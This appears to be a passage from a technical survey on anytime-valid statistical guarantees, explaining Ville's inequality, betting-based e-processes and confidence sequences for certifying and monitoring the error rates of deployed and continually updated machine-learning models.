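Most anytime-valid bounds rest on a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. It concerns supermartingales, random sequences whose expected next value, given the past, is never above the present value. A gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game is the standard example. If M₀, M₁, M₂, … is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero, then

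P( sup_t M_t ≥ 1/δ ) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, a gambler who starts with 1 euro and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 euros, however long the game lasts.

The proof takes a few lines. Let the gambler stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping only means placing no more bets, so the expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1. If the gambler has stopped by round n, the wealth is at least 1/δ, and otherwise it is at least zero. Therefore

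1 ≥ E[wealth after n rounds] ≥ (1/δ) · P(stopped by round n),

and the probability of having stopped by round n is at most δ. This holds for every n, so it also holds for the endless game. (If the wealth approaches 1/δ without reaching it, the same argument at a slightly lower level gives the same bound.)

Markov's inequality, which underlies Hoeffding's bound, gives P(M_t ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ for a single time t. Ville's inequality gives the same bound δ on the probability that M_t ever reaches 1/δ.

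### Betting against a hypothesis

To use Ville's inequality, an analyst needs a game that is unfavourable if the hypothesis is true and profitable if it is false. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such games for any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Take the hypothesis that the gate's risk is at most α = 0.10. Let X_t be 1 if answer t is a wrong release and 0 otherwise, start with M₀ = 1, and update the wealth by

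M_t = M_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t (X_t − α)), with 0 ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/α.

The stake λ_t determines how much the gambler wins on an error and loses on a right answer. Limiting the stake to at most 1/α keeps the wealth from going negative. The stake must also be predictable, meaning the analyst fixes it before seeing answer t, using only past data.

If r_t is the risk of answer t given everything that came before, the expected wealth after the round is M_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t (r_t − α)). When r_t is at most α, this is at most M_{t−1}, whatever the stake. So the wealth is a supermartingale under the hypothesis, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The argument doesn't require the answers to be independent or the risk to be constant, so it can be extended to models that change.

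With a stake of 2 in every round, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. Ten rounds might go like this:

| Round | Answer | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | wrong | 2.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 1.43 |
| 5 | right | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 6 | wrong | 2.8 | 3.21 |
| 7 | wrong | 2.8 | 8.99 |
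| 8 | right | 0.8 | 7.19 |
| 9 | wrong | 2.8 | 20.14 |
| 10 | right | 0.8 | 16.11 |

In round 9 the wealth passes 20, and the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the risk is at most 10%. The rejection stands even though the wealth falls to 16.11 in round 10, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the wealth ever reaches. A single test planned for after the ninth answer would have given stronger evidence, since the probability of four or more errors in nine answers is only 0.8% at a risk of 10%. The sequential test gives weaker evidence because it allows the analyst to look after every answer.

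Each stake must be predictable, meaning that it is chosen before the answer is seen. A bettor who could see each answer first would stake 2 on the wrong ones and nothing on the right ones. At a risk of exactly 10%, the expected factor would be 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 2.8 = 1.18 per round, so the wealth would grow quickly even though the hypothesis is true.

The wealth is an e-process, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops, provided the hypothesis is true. With a stake of 2, it is also a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed answers at a risk of 28% divided by their probability at a risk of 10%. The statistician Abraham Wald built his sequential tests of the 1940s on such ratios. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that, when the hypothesis fixes the mean of a bounded quantity, every exactly fair supermartingale is the wealth from some betting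 strategy of this form.

### From tests to a confidence sequence

The operator also wants to know which values of the risk remain plausible, beyond whether a single value can be rejected. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas play a separate game against every candidate value m between 0 and 1, with α replaced by m. After each answer, the confidence set consists of all values whose game has not yet reached 1/δ. The true risk is one of the candidates, and its game has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so the true risk stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

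Excluding values on both sides takes two bets, with half the capital on the risk being higher than m and half on its being lower. In the ten-round example, the half bet on a higher risk would have reached only 10.07 by round 9, so 10% would still have been in the two-sided set. An operator who wants only an upper limit can bet all the capital in one direction.

The idea of a confidence sequence goes back to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967. Robbins and his collaborators developed it over the following years, and Howard and colleagues extended it to a wide range of data without assuming a particular distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, their simplest formula gives an interval that extends on each side of the observed rate by

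0.85 · √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ) ) / n ).

A cruder way to get a confidence sequence uses only ordinary intervals. An analyst can allow the interval after n labels a failure probability of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The probability that any interval fails is at most this sum, so all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the failure probability allowed after 1,000 labels is about 3 in 100 million.

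For δ = 0.05, the table compares how far the intervals extend on each side:

| Labels | Hoeffding, one fixed time | Howard and colleagues, all times | Hoeffding with δₙ, all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.034 |

The better method's interval stays about 1.5 times as wide as the fixed-time interval. The cruder method's interval goes from 1.9 to 2.5 times as wide, because the shrinking allowance adds 2 · ln n inside the square root.

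### Where the log log n comes from

The crude method is wasteful because it treats the looks after 1,000 and 1,001 labels as separate risks of failure, although they share almost all their data. Howard and colleagues instead divide time into epochs, each for example twice as long as the last. A single application of Ville's inequality covers every look within an epoch, so the analyst only has to divide δ among the epochs, of which there are about log₂ n after n labels. If epoch k gets a share proportional to 1/k², the added term is about 2 · ln k, which grows like ln ln n because k is close to log₂ n. Howard and colleagues call the method stitching because it joins one boundary per epoch into a single curve.

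The double logarithm grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that it is only about 5.2 for n = 10⁸⁰, the number of atoms in the universe. But an anytime-valid bound cannot avoid it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the standardized error of a running average keeps returning to about √(2 · ln ln n). This level passes 1.96 at around n = 900 and grows without limit, so any interval that uses a constant multiple of the standard error will eventually miss the true mean.

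An operator who checks rarely can get a narrower interval from the crude method by counting checks instead of labels. If the operator checks once every 1,000 labels, the check at 10,000 labels is the tenth, and the interval extends 0.021 on each side. This is as narrow as the better method's interval, but the guarantee covers only the scheduled checks.

For low error rates, the choice of bound can matter more than the number of looks. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, but the standard deviation for a gate with a 5% risk is 0.22. After 1,000 labels, an ordinary normal approximation for this gate extends only 0.014 on each side, a third of Hoeffding's 0.043. Betting methods adapt to the actual variance. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, give a confidence sequence that,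 for large n, extends about σ · √(2 · ln ln n / n) on each side, where σ is the true standard deviation. No method can improve on this width in the long run. In their simulations with 10,000 observations, the sequence was about half as wide as a standard one when σ was half its assumed maximum.

### A monitor and a certifier

In the ten-round game, we assumed that the gate was safe and looked for evidence that it was not. A monitor works the same way, keeping the gate in use until the wealth reaches 1/δ. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm, but not the chance of missing a real problem.

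Suppose the true risk is 15%, the promised level is 10%, and the monitor bets a stake of 2 in every round. A typical run of 100 answers has 15 errors and multiplies the wealth by 2.8¹⁵ · 0.8⁸⁵ ≈ 0.03. The wealth shrinks even though the hypothesis is false, and the monitor has less than a 40% chance of ever raising an alarm. Stakes that adapt to past errors would eventually detect the problem, but nobody could say in advance how long that would take. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe.

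Farran's monitor is another example. It tests for changes in calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and what happens. Its starting hypothesis is that this match stays the same over time, so it should not raise an alarm for a model that has been badly calibrated from the first day. The monitor can also miss a real change because it compares each new observation with all earlier ones. As observations from after the change accumulate, new ones look less and less unusual.

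A certifier starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the risk is at least α, and it permits use only when the evidence contradicts this. The bet now pays on right answers:

M_t = M_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t (α − X_t)), with 0 ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/(1 − α).

A gate is now approved when the wealth reaches 1/δ, so by Ville's inequality, a gate whose risk is too high has at most a δ chance of approval. With α = 0.10 and a stake of 0.5, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. The ten answers in the table would leave a wealth of 0.12, far below the 20 needed for approval.

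Even a good gate takes time to certify. If its true risk is 5%, the wealth typically takes about 180 answers to reach 20. With the largest stake, 29 right answers in a row are enough, the same number a fixed-time binomial test requires, but a single error before then would reduce the wealth to zero. Until the gate is certified, the operator has to keep it closed or have people check the answers. If the true risk is close to 10%, the monitor and the certifier may both run for a very long time without reaching a decision.

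### Loosening a gate as labels arrive

A gate has many possible thresholds, and the operator wants the loosest one that is safe. In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) run a certifier for each threshold. Their method, A-RCPS, starts with a threshold so strict that the risk is zero. After each label, it moves to the loosest threshold for which every stricter one has a wealth of at least 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true marginal risk of the chosen threshold is at most α at every moment.

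Scanning many thresholds requires no correction for multiple tests, as with the fixed-time bound of Bates and colleagues. The method can choose an unsafe threshold only if the certifier at the threshold where the true risk equals α reaches 1/δ by chance. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most δ.

Labels are expensive, so Xu and colleagues let the operator choose a probability q_t of requesting a label for answer t. An unlabelled answer counts as no loss, and a labelled error counts as 1/q_t errors. If the operator checks 30% of answers at random, each error found counts as about 3.3 errors. On average, this extra weight makes up for the errors that go unchecked, so the game remains unfavourable under the hypothesis. q_t must never fall below a fixed positive minimum, because otherwise a single error could count for so much that the wealth would go negative.

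The best policy concentrates labels on questions where it is hard to predict whether the answer is wrong. Ideally, the probability of labelling a question is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given that question. The operator can also include an estimate of the expected loss in the wager, usually taken from the model's own probabilities. The wealth grows faster with a good estimate and more slowly with a bad one, but even a bad estimate can't invalidate the guarantee.

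Xu and colleagues tested the method with α = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and a budget to label 30% of the data. In a simulation with 100 runs of 2,500 labels each, and on ImageNet images with 3,000 labels per run, the targeted policies got closer to the best safe threshold than either labelling everything or choosing 30% at random. In both experiments, every policy kept the rate of unsafe thresholds below 5%. But these comparisons are per label, and at a 30% budget, collecting 2,500 labels takes about 8,300 questions. An operator with plenty of labels but little traffic might still prefer to label everything.

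### A calibration set that grows

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) starts from the more familiar calibration set and lets it grow. It shows that standard conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only on average, has a 48% chance of producing a threshold with a true error rate above 10% when there are 500 calibration examples and α = 0.10. The high-probability methods limit this chance for one sample size, but not for an operator who recalculates the threshold as new labels arrive.

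Their rule is to choose the loosest threshold whose average loss on the n calibration examples is at most α − γₙ. The correction γₙ is a safety margin that shrinks as n grows. For losses between 0 and 1 and α of at most one half, it is

γₙ = 1.44 · √( α(1 − α) · hₙ / n ), where hₙ = 2 · ln( log₂(n/m) + 1 ) + ln( π²/(6δ) ).

Here m is the smallest number of labels at which the rule can give a useful threshold. Before that, the margin is larger than α, and the method uses its safest setting. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, m is 66. The term log₂(n/m) + 1 counts the doublings since m, so the formula is another case of stitching. The proof needs only one confidence bound, for the losses at the threshold whose true risk is α. As long as the average loss at that threshold stays above α − γₙ, the rule never picks a looser one.

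The next table shows the largest number of wrong releases that three guarantees allow at α = 0.10, with δ = 0.05 where it applies:

| Calibration examples | On average | One fixed time (exact binomial) | All times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 84 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 950 | 880 |

With 1,000 examples, the anytime-valid rule allows 64 wrong releases, slightly more than the 61 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for a single look, because the correction uses the variance at a 10% risk (0.09) rather than the worst-case variance (0.25). An operator can raise the limit at 1,000 examples from 64 to 74 by setting m to 1,000 in advance, but this delays the first useful threshold from 66 labels to 256.

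Hultberg and colleagues also prove that the method becomes less overcautious as n grows, provided no single example changes the average loss much, as when all scores are distinct. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true risk then stays between α and a lower limit that approaches α at a rate of √(ln ln n / n). For the miscoverage loss, under a mild continuity condition, any predetermined correction that shrinks faster than this will, with probability 1, let the true risk exceed α infinitely often. The standard conformal correction and the fixed-time correction both shrink too fast.

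The simulations are consistent with the theory. In a regression problem with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, many runs with the standard or the fixed-time correction had a true error rate above 5% at some sample size. With the anytime-valid correction, the error rate in most runs stayed below 5% throughout and moved towards it. The study plots these runs but doesn't count those that exceeded 5%, so the results don't show how close the anytime-valid method's failure rate comes to the permitted 10%. On ImageNet, the method needed only slightly more calibration data than the other two to produce prediction sets of the same size.

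An extension covers test data drawn from a different distribution than the calibration data. It weights each calibration example by how much more or less common it is in the new distribution. The operator must know these weights exactly. In a simulation, the error rate approached its target much more slowly than it did without the shift.

### What has to stay frozen

Xu and colleagues let the operator adjust the stakes, the labelling policy and the estimate of the expected loss after every answer, provided that each choice uses only past data. The gated model, however, must stay the same. The proof assumes independent examples from one distribution and a risk that depends only on the threshold.

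A certifier that kept running through an update would mix evidence about two different models. Suppose a gate has a risk of 5% for 2,000 answers, and fine-tuning then raises it to 15%. With a stake of 0.5, the wealth at the time of the update is typically around 200 trillion. It then falls by about 5% per answer, so it stays above 20 for roughly another 620 answers. Until then, the certifier would approve a gate whose risk is one and a half times the promised limit. An operator who treated the first approval as final would never discover the mistake.

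The guarantee of Hultberg and colleagues has the same limit. Their calibration set can grow without end, and the operator can recalculate the threshold after every label, but the scores must always come from the same predictor. The proof therefore no longer applies once fine-tuning changes the predictor. They leave online model updates to future work.

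## Can the running error of a changing model be bounded?

An operator can bound the running error of a model that changes after every answer, whatever the training does to it. The bound requires only that someone score each answer before the model trains on it. But it relates the running error to the average risk so far, and the current version can be much worse than that average.

### Score first, train afterwards

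Let X_t be the loss on answer t, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let r_t be the current risk, the expected loss of the version that gives answer t. The operator has fixed that version before question t arrives, so the difference

D_t = X_t − r_t

has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before. Statisticians call such a term a martingale difference. Averaging over the first n answers gives

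running error − average risk so far = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n.

The terms are dependent, because an error in round 3 can change the training and therefore the risk in round 4, but they are uncorrelated. By round 4 the value of D₃ is known, and D₄ has mean zero whatever that value was, so the product D₃·D₄ averages to zero. The variances therefore add as they do for independent terms. Each variance is at most 1/4, so the gap between the running error and the average risk has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.016 after 1,000 answers.

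The confidence sequence of Howard and colleagues also works for martingale differences. It bounds the gap at all times simultaneously, and its widths are the same for a changing model as for a frozen gate. The argument holds for any learning rate and any training data, including data that an attacker has chosen.

The bound is no longer valid if the developer fine-tunes the model on question t and its right answer before scoring the model on that question. A model that memorises the answers will then have a running error near zero, even if it fails on 30% of fresh questions. Leaving out some scores after seeing them has a similar effect.

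*Beating the Holdout* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) describes progressive validation, a procedure that uses scarce test data for both testing and training. The learner is tested on one held-out example, adds it to the training set and retrains before moving to the next. The error estimate is in many ways as good as one from an ordinary hold-out set, yet with 1,000 held-out examples the average version of the model has already trained on about 500 of them. The procedure estimates the average risk of all the versions, which is also the risk of a system that picks one of them at random for each new question.

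Few operators would want to deploy such a system. In the early 2000s, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Alex Conconi and Claudio Gentile used the same martingale to turn a sequence of versions into one good model, which is called online-to-batch conversion. They assumed that all examples come independently from one distribution. If the loss is convex in the prediction, averaging the versions' predictions is enough, because the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. For plain right-or-wrong errors, their method selects one version by its record on the examples that came after it, with a penalty for short records. At least one version must have a risk no higher than the average, but it may not be the latest. If the questions drift too, the version with the best record may be out of date.

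### What the average hides

Suppose a model's risk is 5% for 900 rounds, and then a bad update raises it to 30% for the next 100. The expected number of errors is 45 + 30 = 75, so the running error after 1,000 rounds is about 7.5%. An operator who only checks that the running error is below 10% would miss the problem, although the current risk is three times that limit.

At this rate, the running error passes 10% only after 225 bad rounds. Proving with 95% confidence that the average risk is above 10% takes about 630 bad rounds with the formula of Howard and colleagues. A longer run of good rounds beforehand lengthens the delay. After 9,000 good rounds, the running error would take 2,250 bad rounds to reach 10%.

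One remedy, proposed in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023), is to compute a new confidence sequence at each moment, starting with the newest observation and extending into the past. The method raises an alarm when this sequence conflicts with the ordinary one that started at the beginning. For a frozen model whose data change, the expected detection delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger. In exchange, methods of this type usually limit how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever having one.

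### Certifying a recent window

Another remedy is to leave the distant past out of the calculation altogether. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built a controller called Drift2Act that certifies the current model on a window of recent examples. At step t it draws n examples uniformly at random from the window, obtains their labels and measures the current model's error on them. To this it adds the margin

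√( ln(π²n²/(6δ_t)) / (2n) ), where δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

If the total is at or below the target, the system continues. Otherwise it hands questions to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

Certification takes many labels because the margin divides the failure probability twice in the crude way described earlier, once over the number of labels and once over time. With the study's target of 20% and δ = 0.05, the controller needs 371 labels at step 1,000 even if the model gets all of them right, and almost 700 if the model gets 5% wrong.

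The certificate makes no assumption about how the data drifted before or during the window, but it requires the random draw to be independent of the labels nobody has seen yet. An operator who labels mainly the questions that users complained about, or mainly the easy ones, would break this condition.

Even a valid certificate covers only the current model's average loss on a window of past questions. This differs from the average risk so far, because it is computed by running the current model on old questions. It also differs from the current risk, because the next question may be unlike those in the window. In the experiments, labels arrive after 50 steps, so the window has to end 50 steps before the current one. A sudden change in the questions during those 50 steps would not affect the certificate.

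Retraining creates a further problem when it uses labels from the window. Suppose the model has memorised 400 of the window's 1,000 examples and fails on 30% of the other 600. Its average loss on the window is 18%, which can pass a 20% target if there are enough labels, but it will fail on 30% of new questions. The controller's protocol allows this because it retrains the model on all labelled data, including the audit examples.

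Lamaakal and colleagues report that the certificate reduced safety violations, meaning steps where the risk was above the target. On a stream of tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), the full controller had 0 violations, the same controller without the certificate had 7, and a system that only raised alarms had 46. On DomainNet, which moves between sketches, paintings and photographs, the counts were 1, 11 and 63. The count of 0 on Camelyon17 is hard to reconcile with the reported recovery time of 62 steps. The study defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a drift until the risk is at or below the target again, so a run without violations should have a recovery time of zero. The results therefore support the ranking of the methods better than they support the count of 0.

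### Monitoring a classifier that adapts itself

All the methods so far need labels, which many deployed classifiers never receive. Some of these classifiers still learn through test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model's parameters on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. One common method, TENT, changes the normalization layers to make the model's predictions more confident. This often helps when the images become noisier, but it can also make the model assign every image to the same class.

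The monitoring of such models builds on work with a frozen one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, looked for changes in the data that raise a model's risk by more than a chosen tolerance, so that harmless changes do not trigger an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, replaced the single model with a sequence p₁, p₂, … and tested these hypotheses:

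- No alarm needed: the average risk of p₁, …, p_t is at most the original model's risk before deployment plus a tolerance ε, for every t.
- Alarm needed: at some time t, the average risk is higher than that.

The alarm rule compares two bounds. An ordinary confidence interval from labelled data gives an upper bound U on the original model's risk. A confidence sequence from the stream gives a lower bound L_t on the average risk so far. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε. A false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues set these at 0.025 for U and 0.175 for L_t, which allows a false alarm in up to one deployment in five.

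For the error rate, they chose ε = 0.05 and used 1,000 labelled examples. Their formula gives a U that is 0.061 above the measured error. Adding ε means that an alarm requires evidence that the average error has risen about 11 percentage points above the error measured before deployment.

The algorithm adapts the model to each batch of images, without using labels, before classifying that batch, so the model is not fixed before its next examples arrive. The martingale argument still holds if each batch is treated as one observation, because a batch's average error minus its expected value given all earlier batches has mean zero. The risk is then the expected error of adapting to a new batch and then classifying it, and the sample size is the number of batches.

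### A lower bound without labels

If labels are available, L_t comes directly from the observed errors. Without them, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest probability it gives to any class. An image counts as flagged if its uncertainty is above a threshold. For every version,

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong.

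The first term on the right needs no labels. The other two do, so the method replaces both with a single figure from before deployment, the share of labelled examples that the original model flagged although it was right. This gives

average risk so far ≥ average share flagged − original share flagged but right.

The inequality holds under one assumption. On average over the stream, the share flagged but right must be no larger than the original share flagged but right plus the stream's share of unflagged errors. Some invented figures show how this can work or fail:

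| Situation | Flagged | Flagged but right | Unflagged but wrong | True error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 15% | 6% | 4% | 13% | |
| Stream: uncertainty still informative | 30% | 8% | 5% | 27% | 24% |
| Stream: model has become too unsure | 30% | 14% | 5% | 21% | 24% |
| Stream: model has become too sure | 5% | 1% | 25% | 29% | −1% |

A model that has become underconfident violates the assumption, since 14% is more than 6% + 5%. The bound then exceeds the true error and can cause a false alarm. A model that has become overconfident satisfies the assumption, but the bound is useless because a serious rise in errors goes unnoticed.

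To limit both problems, the method chooses a new threshold after each adaptation step. It runs the adapted model on the original labelled examples and picks the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. A fixed threshold would soon fail with TENT, which lowers uncertainty by design. But the labelled examples come from before deployment, so the new threshold corrects for changes in the model but only partly for changes in the images. Checking the assumption would require labels from the stream, which the operator doesn't have.

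### What the monitor detected

In their main tests, Schirmer and colleagues ran four adaptation methods on image streams and hid the known labels from the monitor. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no change in the data, the monitor raised no alarm. With the strongest level of added noise, it raised an alarm for every method within 25 batches, or fewer than 800 images.

The other two streams contained natural changes. Yearbook consists of American high-school portraits, which a small network sorts by gender. The training portraits date from 1930 to 1969 and the test portraits from 1970 to 2013. The error rate rose above the limit, and the monitor detected it. FMoW-Time consists of satellite images of 62 types of land use, with training data up to 2014 and test data from 2015 to 2017. The error rate rose steadily but stayed under the limit, and the monitor correctly gave no alarm.

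In a separate test, the noise grew gradually. Adaptation with TENT delayed the average error from passing the limit but did not prevent it. The bound computed without labels closely followed the one computed with labels, so the lack of labels delayed detection only slightly. Treating the model's uncertainty as its error rate missed the problem in all but one case.

Schirmer and colleagues also made a model collapse on purpose by running TENT with a very high learning rate. After a few steps the model put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. This is surprising because the monitor relies on the failing model's own outputs. The new thresholds probably explain the alarm. A collapsed model is wrong on nearly all the labelled examples, so the best threshold flags nearly everything, and the share of images flagged rises sharply.

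All of these failures started early or built up gradually. The monitor tests the average risk since deployment, so a model that collapsed after thousands of good batches would trigger the alarm much later. The right measure of uncertainty also depends on the adaptation method. For two methods that change only the last layer, the bound became so loose that the monitor missed severe noise. Using the distance to the nearest class prototype as the uncertainty measure gave tighter bounds. Finding this out required labels, which an operator with a new adaptation method might not have.

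### Evidence for each threshold

In Khosravi and Huo's example, a hospital needs a certifier rather than a monitor. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, is for language models that keep training through online LoRA, where an automatic verifier can score every answer. The hospital's verifier checks doses, contraindications and guideline citations. The method doesn't count errors that the verifier can't detect.

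The method considers 15 thresholds at once. Let A_t(q) be 1 if threshold q would release answer t and 0 if it would withhold it, and let V_t be 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The increment for threshold q is

A_t(q) · ((1 − V_t) − α).

With α = 0.10, the increment is −0.10 for a correct answer that q would release, 0.90 for a wrong one, and 0 for an answer that q would withhold. Its expected value is at most zero exactly when the error rate among the released answers is at most 10%. The increment therefore tests the selective risk, while the method of Xu and colleagues tests the marginal risk.

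Each threshold has its own e-process, which grows and shrinks like the certifier's wealth described earlier. A bet of 0.5 again multiplies it by 1.05 after a correct release and by 0.55 after an error, so one error cancels the growth from about 12 correct releases. In practice, the method adjusts the bet to the threshold's past record, up to a maximum of 0.56 at this α.

The method applies a Bonferroni correction for the 15 thresholds and reserves some of δ for later restarts. In the first period each threshold gets 6δ/(π²·15), or about 0.002 when δ = 0.05. The evidence must then reach 493 for a certificate, which takes 128 correct releases in a row. A simpler version that never restarts gives each threshold δ/30 and needs 132. With the hospital's limit of 5% and the same bet, each correct release increases the evidence by only 2.5%, and the method with restarts needs 252.

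If 5% of the answers that a threshold would release are wrong, certifying it at α = 0.10 typically takes about 380 such answers, or roughly 630 questions if the threshold releases 60% of all answers. Khosravi and Huo prove that the waiting time grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, and that no test can avoid this growth. The maximum they guarantee in this example is about 32,000 questions, far above the typical figure. An operator who wants faster certificates therefore needs a score that separates right from wrong answers more clearly.

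The gate uses the largest certified threshold and withholds every answer if there is none. The method of Xu and colleagues certifies a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. This avoids dividing δ, so a single threshold would need only 62 correct releases in a row. But a very strict threshold releases few answers, so its evidence accumulates slowly, which would delay certification of all the looser ones. Under the rule of Khosravi and Huo, a loose threshold whose evidence accumulates quickly can be certified without the stricter ones, which allows the gate to start releasing answers.

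The verifier has to check withheld answers too. Otherwise a threshold looser than the one in use could never gain evidence, and a gate that starts closed would stay closed. Khosravi and Huo also start the e-processes with evidence from calibration data collected before deployment. This opens the gate sooner, but some of that evidence comes from a model that has since changed.

### Safe once or safe now?

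Each e-process remains valid however the model changes, provided that the weights and the scoring rule for answer t are fixed before the verifier checks that answer. But it tests the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe in every round. If the evidence reaches 493, the operator can reject this hypothesis and conclude that the threshold was safe in at least one round, which may have been months ago.

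Without restarts, the method never withdraws a certificate, so a threshold stays approved even if a later update makes it unsafe. The betting argument contains no error, since the threshold was safe when it passed.

Evidence that a gate was once safe is not a good reason to release an answer today. A monitor doesn't have this problem, because it tests the opposite hypothesis. *Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) monitors a frozen model while adding noise to the evidence to protect personal data. It tests the hypothesis that the risk is below the limit for every example. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the risk was above the limit at some point, which is a good reason to investigate even if the risk has since fallen.

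Khosravi and Huo close the gap by assuming that the frontier, the loosest safe threshold at any moment, never moves towards stricter thresholds, so a threshold that has become safe remains safe. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold is safe when it is used, which lets them bound the running error among released answers. They state that this stability assumption does not follow from their other conditions, which concern each round separately.

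Khosravi and Huo's experiment gives reason to doubt the assumption that the frontier never falls. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in eight rounds of 100 problems each, with α = 0.40, and estimated the frontier after each round. It fell in rounds 2, 4 and 6. Some of this may be noise, since an error rate of 40% measured on 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points. Khosravi and Huo take the result as a sign that the total movement is limited, which is a weaker condition.

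For less stable models they offer a version that restarts at scheduled times. Every restart cancels all certificates and sets the evidence back to 1. The assumption then has to hold only between restarts, but each new period gets a smaller part of δ. The next table uses a bet of 0.5, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05:

| Period | Evidence needed | Correct releases in a row | Typical number of answers if 5% are wrong |
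|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 493 | 128 | 380 |
| 10 | 49,300 | 222 | 660 |
| 52 | 1.3 million | 290 | 860 |

For models that train aggressively, Khosravi and Huo recommend restarting every 200 to 500 rounds. By the tenth period, certifying a threshold with 5% errors would typically take 660 answers, so the certificate would usually come too late to be useful. Longer periods would leave enough time but also give the model more time to get worse under an old certificate. The proof also allows periods that end exactly when the frontier falls, which helps the analysis, but an operator cannot see the frontier fall and so cannot time a restart to it.

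### Can the score calibration go stale?

Conformal Selective Acting also assumes that looser thresholds have higher error rates. Khosravi and Huo try to ensure this with a single calibration before deployment. They ask the model each question five times and use the share of matching answers as the raw score. They then apply isotonic calibration to held-out data, fitting the error rate as a function that never decreases as agreement falls. If answers with four matches are wrong more often than answers with three, the fit merges the two groups instead of reordering them. Five samples give at most five groups, so scores based on agreement alone allow at most five different gates, although the method divides δ among 15 thresholds.

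Fine-tuning can change the order of the groups by error rate. In the live experiments the model trains on its own correct answers, which could also make it more consistent in its mistakes. Suppose that after some updates, 40% of answers have full agreement and 14% of these are wrong, while 6% of the rest are wrong. A gate that releases only answers with full agreement then has an error rate of 14%, and a gate that releases everything has a rate of 0.4·14% + 0.6·6% = 9.2%. If the limit is 10%, only the looser gate is safe. The proof's assumption that every threshold stricter than a safe one is also safe is false in this case.

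The e-process for each threshold uses the verifier's actual results and does not depend on the calibration, so each test remains valid even if the calibration is stale. But the claim that every threshold up to the frontier is safe may then be false.

Calibration improved during the eight-round experiment, with the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy falling from 0.073 to 0.050. But all the training used the same kind of mathematics problem. The sudden shifts that Shihab and colleagues measured came from training on new tasks, and nobody has tested this calibration under those conditions. Khosravi and Huo advise operators to track the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and to consider an early restart if it stays more than 20% above its initial level. This is a sensible warning sign, although an average over all answers can stay low while predictions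 get worse for one group of answers and better for another.

The method also allows the operator to refit the score between rounds, if the refit uses only past data. But after a refit, the same numerical threshold may release different answers. Some of the evidence for that threshold was gathered under the old score, so the stability assumption has to cover changes in the score as well as the model.

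## Can each new version be certified before it is used?

An operator who replaces the model at distinct moments, say once a week, can test each new version on fresh labelled data before it answers any users. The operator then doesn't have to assume that a threshold stays safe through an update. But this takes a long series of certificates, and if each has a 5% chance of being wrong and the calibration sets are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is wrong is 99.4%. Splitting the 5% equally among them, so that each has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, lowers this to 4.9%.

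An equal split works only if the operator knows the number of versions in advance. Otherwise the operator can use shrinking shares, such as the 6δ/(π²r²) of the crude confidence sequence, with r now counting versions. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses shares that shrink more slowly. The k-th test that draws on the budget gets

δ / ( 3.39 · k · ln²(k+1) ).

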